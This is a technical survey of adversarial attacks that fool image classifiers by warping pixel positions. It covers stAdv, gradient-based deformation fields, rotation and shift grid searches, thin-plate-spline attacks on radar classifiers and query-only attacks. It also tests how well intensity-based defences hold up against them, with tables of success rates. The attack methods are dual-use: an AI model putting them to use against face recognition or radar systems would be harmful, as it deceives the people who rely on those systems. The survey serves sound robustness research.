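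### stAdv: penalising roughness

stAdv starts from a target label $k$ and minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\min_t \;\; \max\Big(\max_{i \ne k} F_i(x') - F_k(x'),\; 0\Big) \;+\; \tau\, L_{\text{flow}}(t)$$

The first term is the amount by which the target's score trails the highest other score, or zero if the target leads. The second is the weighted roughness penalty. Once the target leads, only the penalty matters, so the algorithm keeps smoothing the field until the target is barely ahead. An attacker who wants a more confident error can replace the zero in the first term with another constant, but Xiao and colleagues used zero.

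The weight $\tau$, which Xiao's group set to 0.05, controls how strongly the loss penalizes roughness. Suppose the target's score trails by 5 points. Leaving the picture alone gives a loss of 5, while a successful field with roughness $R$ gives a loss of $0.05R$, so the field is the better solution only if $R$ is below 100. With displacements in pixels, rotating a 32 by 32 picture by 2 degrees has a roughness of about 139 and would give a loss of about 7, so the algorithm would leave the label unchanged rather than use that rotation. For some examples, the group searched for a weight between 0.0005 and 0.05 that would let the attack succeed with as little deformation as possible.

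They minimise the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. L-BFGS uses the gradients from the last several steps to estimate how the objective curves, which usually gives a better direction than the current gradient alone. It then tries a step in that direction and shortens it until the objective has fallen enough. Zhang and Wang think this requires too much computation for training a classifier on deformed pictures, where the attack has to run on every batch.

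The penalty discourages abrupt changes in the displacement field but doesn't make stAdv bend whole objects. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that, whatever the penalty's weight, the attack tends to rearrange pixels locally in a few regions and leaves the overall shape unchanged. This is consistent with the displacements being concentrated at edges. A classifier that resists stAdv may therefore still fail when the whole image is rotated or shifted.

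### The generalised gradient sign method

Zhang and Wang adapted PGD, the multi-step intensity attack, to displacement fields. A displacement has two components, so its direction takes the place of the sign that PGD uses. The method divides each pixel's flow gradient by its own length:

$$t^{n+1}(u) = \Pi\left(t^{n}(u) + a\, \frac{\nabla_{t(u)} L}{\|\nabla_{t(u)} L\|_2}\right)$$

The step size is $a$, and $\Pi$ shortens any displacement longer than the budget $\delta$ to length $\delta$ without changing its direction. The attack starts from a random field within the budget. In their tests, Zhang and Wang took 20 steps of 0.15 pixels under a budget of 0.3.

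The division makes sense if the attacker cares only about the longest displacement. In the linear approximation, if pixel $u$ can move by at most $\delta$, the loss rises most when it moves the full distance in the direction of its flow gradient. Pixels with little influence should also move that far, because moving them doesn't limit how far other pixels can move. In the worked example, this rule would close the score gap with displacements of 0.22 for the first three pixels. ADef's solution has a smaller sum of squares but needs a longest displacement of 0.3. ADef's reported displacements are thus not the shortest that could fool those networks.

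The same division removes most of the concentration at edges. The step is as long for a pixel in faint shading as for one on a sharp outline, unless the pixel's gradient is exactly zero. There is no smoothing, so neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions.

The method adds each step to the deformation field and always applies that field to the original image, so the field kept within the budget is exactly the one that produced the result. In ADef, the total field only approximates the deformation that produced the result.

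### Combining a budget with smoothness

Later attacks often combine a fixed budget with a smooth field. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adapted stAdv to photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and called the result Elastic. The attacker optimises a rough field $W$ whose components may not exceed a limit $\varepsilon$, but warps the picture with a smoothed copy of it:

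$$V = G * W, \qquad \|W(u)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } u$$

Here $G$ is a Gaussian filter with a width of about 3 pixels, and the star means that $G$ averages $W$ around each point. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the smoothed field also stays within the limit, and the attacker doesn't need a penalty term with a weight to tune.

Nan and colleagues use a similar construction in their distortion attack, with a filter 1.5 pixels wide. They search for the field with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically.

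A second network can also be trained to produce the field. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) does this to create training pictures for SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images. The attacking network takes in the picture and the object's outline, and returns a displacement field with a fixed maximum. Its output is zero at first, so SAM2 trains on undeformed pictures before deformed ones. The training program applies the same field to the correct outline, because the outline has to move with the object. An image classifier's labels don't need this adjustment, since a small deformation doesn't change the object's class.

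### How often the attacks succeed

All three original attacks fool nearly every undefended network tested in the papers that introduced them. Zhang and Wang report accuracy before and after the attack, so the table shows the fall as a share of the original accuracy to make their results comparable with the others. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred kinds of object, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

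| Attack | Pictures | Network | Accuracy before | Limit on displacement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADef | MNIST | Two small networks | 99.0%, 98.9% | 3 pixels | 99.85%, 99.51% |
| ADef | ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 77.6% | 3 pixels | 98.94% |
| ADef | ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.0% | 3 pixels | 99.78% |
| stAdv | MNIST | Three small networks | 98.6% to 99.1% | None | 99.95% to 100% |
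| stAdv | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 93.2% | None | 99.56% |
| stAdv | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 95.8% | None | 98.84% |
| Gradient sign | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.6% | 0.3 pixels | 99.9% |
| Gradient sign | CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 79.0% | 0.3 pixels | 100% |
| Gradient sign | SVHN | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 97.2% | 0.3 pixels | 92.5% |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks because the limits differ so much. The gradient sign results are the most informative about small movements, since displacements of at most 0.3 pixels reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.6% to 0.1%. ADef's three-pixel limit is ten times as large, but the longest displacement in its successful fields averaged only about 0.6 pixels for the two ImageNet networks.

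Handwritten digits needed more movement than photographs. stAdv's average displacement (root mean square) was about 19 times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, although the pictures are nearly the same size. ADef's longest displacements were about twice as large on MNIST as on ImageNet, though an MNIST picture is much narrower.

The ImageNet rates also count any wrong label as a success, and with a thousand labels, the runner-up is often closely related to the correct one. Alberti shows a ptarmigan classified as a partridge, a similar ground bird, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.027. This counts the same as his example of a red fox classified as a shopping cart.

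Forcing a particular label takes more movement. In one of Alberti's examples, a deformation with a longest displacement of 0.9 pixels changed an image's label from "fig" to "grocery store", but changing it to "gazelle" took 2.6 pixels. Alaifari and colleagues deformed a handwritten 9 so that it was classified as each of the other digits in turn. The longest displacement was 0.57 pixels for a 4, 1.15 for a 7, 2.37 for a 0 and 2.53 for a 1.

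Xia and Li ran four kinds of search against the same undefended networks. The single-step and 20-step attacks carry the fast gradient sign method and PGD over to displacements, with a budget of 0.01 in unspecified units. The third minimises stAdv's objective by stochastic gradient descent instead of L-BFGS. The fourth uses evolution strategies, which try random variations of the field and need only the classifier's confidence in each label. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

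| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 90.1% | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| Single step | 36.3% | 38.5% | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| 20 steps | 7.2% | 10.5% | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| stAdv objective | 14.9% | 18.2% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| Evolution strategies | 5.8% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |

A single step causes most of the drop in accuracy, and repeating it removes most of the accuracy that remains. The result for evolution strategies is the most surprising, because it shows that an attacker can find a full displacement field without access to the network's weights. However, it doesn't show that random search beats gradients. The first two attacks have a fixed budget for the size of the field, while the last two use a weight to balance size against success, so evolution strategies may do better only because their fields are larger.

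### Do people notice the difference?

A high success rate matters only if the warped picture still looks like the original. Xiao and colleagues tested this with 93 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They generated 600 warped pictures from an ImageNet-like collection. In each trial, a participant saw a warped picture and its original side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each participant could do at most 50 trials. Together they made 2,740 judgements, about five per pair.

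Participants chose the warped picture in 47.01% of the trials, with a reported margin of 1.96 percentage points. The expected share would be 50% if the pictures were equally realistic. Xiao's group conclude that their pictures are almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

The result supports "almost", because even the top of the reported range, 48.97%, is below 50%. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the original, they recognised it in about 6% of trials, which is a small effect. The true range may be somewhat wider than reported, because each person judged many pairs.

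Participants judged realism, though, and a picture can look realistic and still differ visibly from the original, for example if a face is slightly narrower. They weren't asked to name the object, so the study gives only indirect evidence that the correct label stayed the same. They also didn't judge noisy pictures from an intensity attack under the same conditions, so the study doesn't show whether warping is harder to notice. Xiao's group compare the two kinds of picture only by showing examples, in which they find the warped pictures more realistic.

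The study used photographs, and its result may not carry over to MNIST. Alaifari and colleagues observe that some of their warped digits took on features of the target class. In one case the top of a 4 curved inwards, making it look more like a 9. People write digits in many ways, and a large enough deformation can turn one digit into another. Some successful attacks on MNIST may therefore produce digits that a person would also find ambiguous, and misclassifying those is a different kind of mistake from labelling a clear photograph of a bicycle as a goldfish.

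Xiao's group argues that people barely notice the warping in its digits because ordinary handwriting varies in similar ways. That explains why the digits look natural, but warping can also turn a digit into a different one that still looks natural.

### Newer attacks and newer models

The original success rates date from 2018 and 2019 and are all for convolutional networks, then the standard design for image classifiers. More recent tests on undefended convolutional networks gave similar results. On 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, the distortion attack that Nan and colleagues published in 2025 reduced the accuracy of a Wide ResNet from 96.68% to zero. On 512 pictures of German traffic signs, it reduced another network's accuracy from 95.11% to 1.56%. The displacement limits were large, at 3 pixels along each axis for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for the signs, although smoothing the field makes the actual displacements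 smaller.

Many current systems instead use vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) attacked such models with deformations that imitate wrinkles in a surface, and concluded that the models remain vulnerable. The attack controls the wrinkles through a set of parameters, so it doesn't test deformations that move each pixel independently.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, used a full displacement field to attack CLIP-style models, which classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a ship". Two of the three models use a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. The third uses ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The attack starts from a random field, clips it to a limit of 0.03 or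 0.04, and adds a smoothness penalty with a weight of 0.05. The paper doesn't state the limit's unit. If it refers to coordinates that run from −1 to 1, 0.04 is 2% of the image width, or twice Zhang and Wang's budget.

They mainly wanted to detect attacked pictures. A detector trained on this attack gave a warped picture a higher suspicion score than a clean one in more than 99% of random pairs, for all three models and three sets of pictures. When the attacker also tried to evade the detector, the figure for one of the transformer models fell to 77% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10, another set of everyday objects. The scores show that the warps leave recognisable traces in the models' responses. But they don't establish that the warps cause misclassification, because a detector might pick up the blur from interpolation even when the label hasn't changed. The evidence that free-form deformations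 fool classifiers is therefore much stronger for convolutional networks than for vision transformers.

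## Can an attacker succeed with only a rotation, a shift or a few control points?

An attacker can often fool a standard network just by rotating and shifting the whole picture, which takes only three numbers instead of a displacement for every pixel. With so few numbers, the attacker can search by trial and error, without access to the network's weights.

### Three numbers

Engstrom and colleagues rotate the picture by an angle $\theta$ about its centre, then shift it by $\delta u$ pixels horizontally and $\delta v$ pixels vertically. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to

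$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

The attacker can rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shift it along each axis by up to roughly 10% of its width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Black fills any area the moved picture no longer covers.

Rotations and shifts move pixels much farther than the free-form attacks do. A rotation by $\theta$ moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, so a 30-degree rotation moves the corners of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 11 pixels, while Zhang and Wang's limit for displacement fields is 0.3 pixels. Zhang and Wang object that people can usually notice the rotations and shifts. Engstrom's group still count the results as similar to the originals, because the object looks the same to a person and real objects don't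 always appear upright and centred.

The group compare three ways of searching for the worst rotation and shift. The gradient search starts from random values and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent, each 1% of the allowed range. "Worst of $k$" tries $k$ random combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. The grid search tries every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 in all. The table gives the accuracy of standard networks under each search, with a single random try for comparison:

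| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random try | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The grid search reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost to zero, even though standard training on this dataset already includes random crops, which shift objects slightly. The true worst-case accuracy may be even lower, because the CIFAR-10 grid tests only every second degree of rotation and shifts in steps of 1.5 pixels.

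On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search with full access to the network work about as well as one random guess and far worse than ten.

The random results also show that some pictures are much easier to attack than others. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 39% chance of being misclassified after a random rotation and shift, ten independent tries would reduce accuracy to $0.609^{10}$, or about 0.7%. The actual accuracy is 20.1%, which means many pictures must still be classified correctly on most random tries. Engstrom's group found the same pattern when they counted the grid points that fooled the classifier for each picture. Most pictures had only a few, but a substantial minority were misclassified at 20% or more of the points.

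### Does the attack work by cutting off the edges?

Rotating or shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame. The classifier might then fail because useful content is missing, which would be weak evidence that it is sensitive to position.

To test this, Engstrom's group placed the pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on the padded pictures. The next table gives accuracy under the grid search for both versions, with shifts and rotations also tested separately:

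| Pictures | Unmoved | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 on black canvas | 91.8% | 83.4% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet on black canvas | 73.6% | 28.0% | 23.8% | 15.4% |

The combined attack remains very effective on the black canvas, and on ImageNet it is even more effective than without the canvas, so lost content can't be the main reason the attack works. Cropping may explain part of the damage from shifts on CIFAR-10, where shifts alone lower accuracy by 26 percentage points without the canvas and only 8 with it. But the networks compared were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cropping exactly.

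Accuracy also depends on how the empty space is filled. Networks trained with black filling lost considerable accuracy when the group filled the space with a mirror image of the picture instead, and vice versa. Training on a random mixture of the two fillings largely removed this problem.

The table also shows that combining rotations and shifts helps the attacker. On MNIST, rotations alone fool the network on 28% of the digits and shifts alone on at most 10%, but together they fool it on 73%. For at least 35% of the digits, therefore, no rotation or shift on the grid fools the network by itself, but a combination does.

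### Why gradient search gets stuck

Engstrom's group plotted the loss for a few randomly chosen pictures against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces have many separate peaks, many of them low. A gradient search climbs a nearby peak and stops there, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. The surfaces for MNIST have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search almost no direction.

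The angles that fool the ImageNet network are similarly scattered. The network may misclassify a picture at one angle, classify it correctly at a larger one, and misclassify it again at an even larger one. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues' searches for intensity perturbations ended at similar losses wherever they started.

A more careful gradient search may do better. ManiFool, the algorithm in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, chooses each step's length to maximize progress and keeps some momentum from the previous step. Its designers found that this made the search less likely to get stuck. Engstrom's group reply that, on a surface this uneven, it is unclear how close ManiFool comes to the result of an exhaustive search.

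One likely source of the unevenness is that convolutional networks shrink a picture as they process it. Many layers keep only some of their values, for example every second one. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) give the example of a detector that responds only when a feature is exactly at its centre. If the layer keeps the values at even positions, it registers a feature at position 10 but misses the same feature at position 11. The response can therefore disappear when the picture shifts by one pixel and return when it shifts by another.

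Under the sampling theorem, a layer can safely discard values only if the remaining ones are close enough together to capture the finest detail in its output. Otherwise the discarded detail distorts what remains, an effect called *aliasing*. The layers of InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network, together reduce the picture by a factor of 60 in each direction. Exact invariance is then guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in each direction, or one in 3,600 possible shifts.

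Azulay and Weiss shrank photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel. No part of a photograph left the frame, and they did not search for a harmful direction. The shift still changed the top label in 11% to 29% of cases, depending on the network and the software package. They also trained classifiers on the early layers of the same kinds of network. These classifiers changed their answer less than 5% of the time after a one-pixel shift, although in that test the shift also moved the edge of the crop.

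*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) provides further evidence by removing the aliasing. The paper modifies XCiT, a vision transformer with some convolutional layers, by filtering out detail that its layers would otherwise distort and changing other parts that depend on absolute position. It tests both networks on every shift of up to 6 whole pixels along each axis, wrapping content that leaves one side around to the other. The worst of these 169 shifts reduced the original network's ImageNet accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9%, but the modified network's only from 81.8% to 81.3%.

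This supports aliasing as a cause of sensitivity to shifts, but because several things changed at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Aliasing probably also contributes to the uneven surface for rotations, since they move different parts of a picture by different fractions of a pixel, but neither experiment tested rotations.

### Do larger models resist shifts?

Training on far more pictures helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, models trained on very large collections of images. They imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224-pixel frame within a 256-pixel photograph, so that a strip of the scene disappeared on one side and a new strip appeared on the other. They used pictures in which the object stayed fully visible. The table gives the share of pictures for which no shift within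 the limit changed the label:

| Model | Up to 1 pixel | Up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 93.5% | 84.2% |

DINOv2 is clearly steadier than ResNet-50, while OpenCLIP is slightly less steady. The figures include every changed label, even if the original label was wrong, so they aren't directly comparable with Engstrom's accuracies.

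The models' internal descriptions of the pictures are less stable than their labels. Shifman and Weiss used each description to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. For DINOv2, a one-pixel shift could change the closest match for about 38% of pictures. This matters for systems that use these descriptions for other tasks. The tests cover only shifts, but rotations did more damage than shifts to the standard networks on all three picture collections in Engstrom's grid search.

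### Why gradients work for full displacement fields

Zhang and Wang's gradient search reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.1% in 20 steps, which they note differs from the earlier finding by Engstrom's group. The two conclusions seem opposed, but the searches solve different problems. Engstrom's attacker chooses 3 numbers and may move some pixels by more than 11 pixels, while Zhang and Wang's chooses 2,048 numbers and may move each pixel by at most 0.3 pixels.

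The number of parameters probably matters because a shift can't use most of the information in the flow gradient. Let $g(u)$ be the flow gradient at pixel $u$. To a first approximation, the largest possible increases in the loss for displacements of length $\delta$ are

$$\text{full field: } \; \delta \sum_u \|g(u)\|_2 \qquad\qquad \text{single shift: } \; \delta\, \Big\| \sum_u g(u) \Big\|_2$$

A full field moves every pixel in its own most harmful direction, so the effects add up, while a shift moves all pixels the same way, so the effects largely cancel. If the vectors had equal lengths and unrelated directions, the effect of a full field would grow with the number of pixels, and the effect of a shift only with the square root of that number. For the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, the full field would have about 32 times the effect. A shift would then need to be nearly 10 pixels long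 to match a full field with displacements of 0.3 pixels. This is a rough estimate, and the approximation behind it fails long before 10 pixels.

The size of the movement probably matters too. A gradient describes how the loss changes over small movements, such as 0.3 pixels, but a search over several pixels and tens of degrees has to cross many of the peaks and dips in the loss that Engstrom's group plotted.

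Neither paper separates the two explanations. Nan and colleagues' gradient attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 with a full field and a limit of 3 pixels per axis, which suggests that a large limit alone doesn't make gradient attacks fail. But the search may have found a successful field close to its starting point, so the result doesn't show that gradients can guide a search over long distances.

### Control points and radar images

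An attacker can also warp an image by moving a few *control points*, and a formula then gives a smooth displacement for every pixel between them. Such a warp takes more numbers to describe than a rotation and shift, which need three, but fewer than a full displacement field.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, use this method against networks that recognise vehicles in radar images. They place nine control points in a 3 by 3 pattern, so the attacker chooses 18 numbers. A *thin-plate spline*, a formula that bends a surface smoothly through given points, then determines each coordinate of the warp:

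$$g(u,v) = a_0 + a_1 u + a_2 v + \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\, U\big(\|P_i - (u,v)\|\big), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \ln r$$

The first three terms can shift, rotate, stretch or slant the picture, and the sum bends it around the control points $P_i$. Solving a set of linear equations gives the coefficients that move each control point to its new position.

The central control point covers the vehicle, and the other eight cover the ground around it. The attack allows larger movements in the background because people notice changes less there and radar classifiers often rely on the background more than they should.

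The attacker needs the network's gradients. The radar group warn that these can be noisy when so few numbers control the whole warp, so their attack averages gradients over several warped copies and adds momentum. The noise fits with the uneven loss surfaces that Engstrom's group found, though the radar study didn't plot the loss.

On MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten vehicle types, the warping attack succeeded on 78.62% of correctly classified images, averaged over eight networks. The best of the eight competing attacks reached 74.11%. The networks included two vision transformers, and the warping attack succeeded 80.65% of the time on ViT and 85.94% on Swin-T. Smooth warps can therefore fool transformers as well as convolutional networks, at least on radar images.

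The lead over intensity attacks is harder to interpret. PGD succeeded only 72.95% of the time on these undefended networks, while in Zhang and Wang's tests it reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to zero accuracy. The ranking probably depends on how much each attack was allowed to change the image, and these limits are hard to equate because brightness changes and displacements have no common unit. However, the warped images scored best on two of three measures of visual similarity.

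The experiments alter image files. A radar system computes its images from reflected signals, so an attacker outside the system would have to manipulate those signals to produce the same warp. Zhang and colleagues say this is still difficult and suggest deceptive jamming as a possible method.

### Deforming medical scans on purpose

*AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mathematics to help plan facial feminisation surgery, which some transgender women choose. The method starts from a three-dimensional scan of a patient's skull and looks for a smooth deformation that makes classifiers label the skull female. Surgeons could use the result as a guide to which bones to reshape.

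The deformation has a lattice of 32 by 32 by 32 control points, each with three coordinates, which makes 98,304 numbers. The radar attack uses far fewer, but a separate displacement for each point of the scan would take 256 times as many. The displacement at any point is a weighted average of the offsets of the 64 nearest control points, with weights from cubic B-splines, which are smooth bell-shaped curves. Two penalties discourage abrupt changes, and the method holds the back half of the scanned volume still.

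The search uses the gradients of six classifiers and concentrates on whichever is hardest to fool. Friedrich's group then tested the results on two classifiers that the search hadn't used. The success rate across both directions of change was 100%, compared with about 71% when the search used only the best classifier. The two test classifiers were similar in design to the other six and were trained on the same scans, so they aren't a fully independent check.

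Unlike an ordinary attack, which should leave people seeing the original class, the deformation here is useful only if people see the change. Eleven raters identified the sex of real skulls correctly 81% of the time, and they saw the intended sex in 63% of the deformed ones. The deformations therefore changed what people saw, but much less reliably than they changed the classifiers' labels.

Without the splines and penalties that kept the deformations smooth, the method produced noise-like patterns of no use to a surgeon. The largest changes in the smooth deformations were in the chin, brow, forehead and cheekbones, where male and female skulls are known to differ. The study used 444 magnetic resonance scans from a Swiss group of people with multiple sclerosis. Friedrich and colleagues plan to collect a larger and more varied set of CT scans, the usual basis for such surgery.

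### Attacks that only query the classifier

The grid and random searches need only the classifier's output. An attacker who submits ten rotated and shifted copies of each CIFAR-10 picture fools the standard network on about 78% of the pictures it originally classified correctly. Trying the full grid raises this to 97%. The attacker can choose all the copies before seeing any of the network's outputs.

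Control points can also help an attacker who can make only a few queries. *RAF* (2022) describes an attack on face recognition that moves some of 68 landmarks on a face, for instance to raise the eyebrows, and warps the rest of the picture to match. Even tiny movements of certain landmarks could hide a person's identity or make the system identify the person as someone else.

A full displacement field has too many numbers for a grid, but an attacker can estimate the gradient from queries. Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *STBA*, do this with ten random fields at a time, scattered around the current best guess. They query the classifier with each warped picture and compute a loss from its scores. The estimated gradient is

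$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \hat{L}_k\, \epsilon_k$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the random part of field $k$ and $\hat{L}_k$ is its loss after rescaling the ten losses to an average of zero. Directions that raise the loss get positive weights and those that lower it get negative ones. The attacker wants a low loss here, so the guess moves against the estimate. The limit on displacement starts small and grows as the search continues.

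STBA also splits each picture into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blur removes. It warps only the detail and then adds the blurred version back. The result isn't a pure location perturbation, because the two layers no longer line up and their sum can contain values that no nearby pixel had.

The attack succeeded 95.9% to 100% of the time within 1,000 queries per picture on sixteen undefended networks across four picture collections. Against VGG-19, a standard network, it averaged 142 queries on CIFAR-10 and 205 on ImageNet. Warping the blurred version of the picture instead of the fine detail reduced the success rate from over 99% to 31% and 28%. This fits the idea that displacements matter mainly at edges, since the fine detail contains most of the sharp changes in brightness.

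STBA needs the classifier's scores, whereas trying a grid of rotations can work with labels alone. STBA avoids an obvious tilt of the whole picture, but Liu and colleagues report that some of their results have visibly jagged distortions. They also warped one picture to fool a network of their own and sent it to three commercial recognition services, whose top five labels changed considerably. One picture isn't enough to tell how often this would happen.

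## Do defences against intensity perturbations also stop location perturbations?

Adversarial training on intensity perturbations substantially protects a network against deformations that move pixels by a fraction of a pixel, but does little against large rotations and shifts. On handwritten digits, it can even make these rotations and shifts more damaging.

The tests differ in how far the attacker may move pixels and in whether the attacker computes the deformation on the defended network or on an undefended one. Using an undefended network makes the test easier for the defence.

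### Movements of a fraction of a pixel

Zhang and Wang ran their generalised gradient sign method on networks with two kinds of intensity training. Multi-step training is Mądry's method, with seven PGD steps per picture. One-step training takes a single attack step and also alters the labels slightly. The attacker had full access to the defended network and could move each pixel by up to 0.3 pixels. The table gives accuracy under this attack and, for comparison, under 20 steps of PGD with the usual bound of 8/255:

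| Pictures | Training | Unaltered | PGD, 8/255 | Deformation, 0.3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-step intensity | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step intensity | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-step intensity | 59.9% | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-step intensity | 72.6% | 25.4% | 23.6% |
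| SVHN | Standard | 97.2% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| SVHN | Multi-step intensity | 93.9% | 47.9% | 76.7% |
| SVHN | One-step intensity | 96.8% | 55.1% | 75.5% |

On CIFAR-10, multi-step training raised accuracy under the deformation attack from 0.1% to 45.6%, although the training included no deformations. The network did about as well against deformations as against the intensity attack it had trained on, and on house numbers it did much better against deformations. These comparisons depend on the attack budgets, and a deformation budget of one pixel would have given lower accuracy against deformations.

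The results for one-step training may be somewhat too favourable, because 20 attack steps may not be enough to find the worst case. When Zhang and Wang raised the number of steps in an intensity attack from 20 to 100, the accuracy of another network with one-step training fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. They didn't report a similar check for deformations.

Xia and Li found the same benefit on smaller networks. They compared intensity adversarial training, with seven PGD steps and a bound of 8/255, with another intensity defence called *input gradient regularisation*. It adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss:

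$$L(x, y) + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x L(x, y)\|_p$$

Training then favours weights for which small changes in pixel values hardly affect the loss. A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger. The next table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the four searches that Xia and Li used on undefended networks:

| Training | Unaltered | Single step | 20 steps | stAdv objective | Evolution strategies |
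|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.0% | 36.3% | 7.2% | 14.9% | 5.8% |
| Intensity adversarial training | 80.7% | 65.5% | 61.3% | 42.1% | 35.7% |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 3000$ | 84.5% | 54.1% | 43.7% | 11.4% | 19.8% |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 5000$ | 83.1% | 54.9% | 46.0% | 19.1% | 24.1% |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 7000$ | 81.8% | 56.2% | 48.5% | 27.8% | 24.8% |

Intensity adversarial training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 7.2% to 61.3%, about 19 percentage points below the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. The gradient penalty helped less. Its weakest setting lowered accuracy under the stAdv objective from 14.9% to 11.4%, and from 18.2% to 13.6% with VGG-11.

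Results on CIFAR-100 were closer. With the strongest penalty, VGG-11 kept 30.0% accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 29.3% for intensity adversarial training. The penalty also did better under the stAdv objective (36.3% vs. 31.9%), but worse under evolution strategies (11.5% vs. 18.9%).

Xia and Li conclude that defences tailored to intensity perturbations are unsuitable for location perturbations. Their figures for the fixed-budget attacks don't support so strong a conclusion, because these defences prevent most of the damage that the 20-step attack does to an undefended ResNet-18. They are still weaker than defences designed for deformations, as Xia and Li show with a penalty on the flow gradient.

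### How large is a budget of 0.01?

Xia and Li give no unit for the displacement budget of 0.01 in the single-step and 20-step attacks. If the unit is pixels, as their formula for the warp suggests, the attacks would change even a sharp edge between black and white by only about 0.01 of the brightness range, or two to three brightness levels, and most of a photograph by far less. It is hard to believe that such small changes would reduce an undefended network's accuracy from 91.0% to 7.2%.

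They used PyTorch, whose standard warping function uses the same coordinates as Jaderberg and colleagues. A more plausible reading is therefore that the budget is 0.16 pixels, or up to 0.23 pixels diagonally if the limit applies to each axis separately.

If the budget is instead a share of the image width, it is close to Zhang and Wang's 0.3 pixels. But their attack left an undefended network with 0.1% accuracy, whereas Xia and Li's left one with 7.2%. The budget is therefore most likely the smaller value, about 0.16 pixels. This is weak evidence because the networks differ, and only the original code could settle the question.

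The other two attacks in the table have no fixed budget. One of them, evolution strategies, reduces the intensity-trained network's accuracy to 35.7%, compared with 61.3% under the 20-step attack. Evolution strategies need less access to the network, so access can't explain the difference. Their deformation fields may be larger, but Xia and Li don't report the sizes. Alternatively, the defended network's gradients may mislead the 20-step search.

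### Deformations computed on another network

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv against networks with three kinds of intensity training. One used single-step perturbations from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one used perturbations computed on several other networks, and one used PGD. The bounds were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. stAdv succeeded 28% to 50% of the time across all of them. The table gives the attack success rates for the PGD-trained networks, including those of C&W, an intensity attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a small perturbation by optimisation:

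| Pictures | Network | FGSM | C&W | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 48.4% |
| MNIST | B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.8% |
| MNIST | C | 2.1% | 1.0% | 28.1% |
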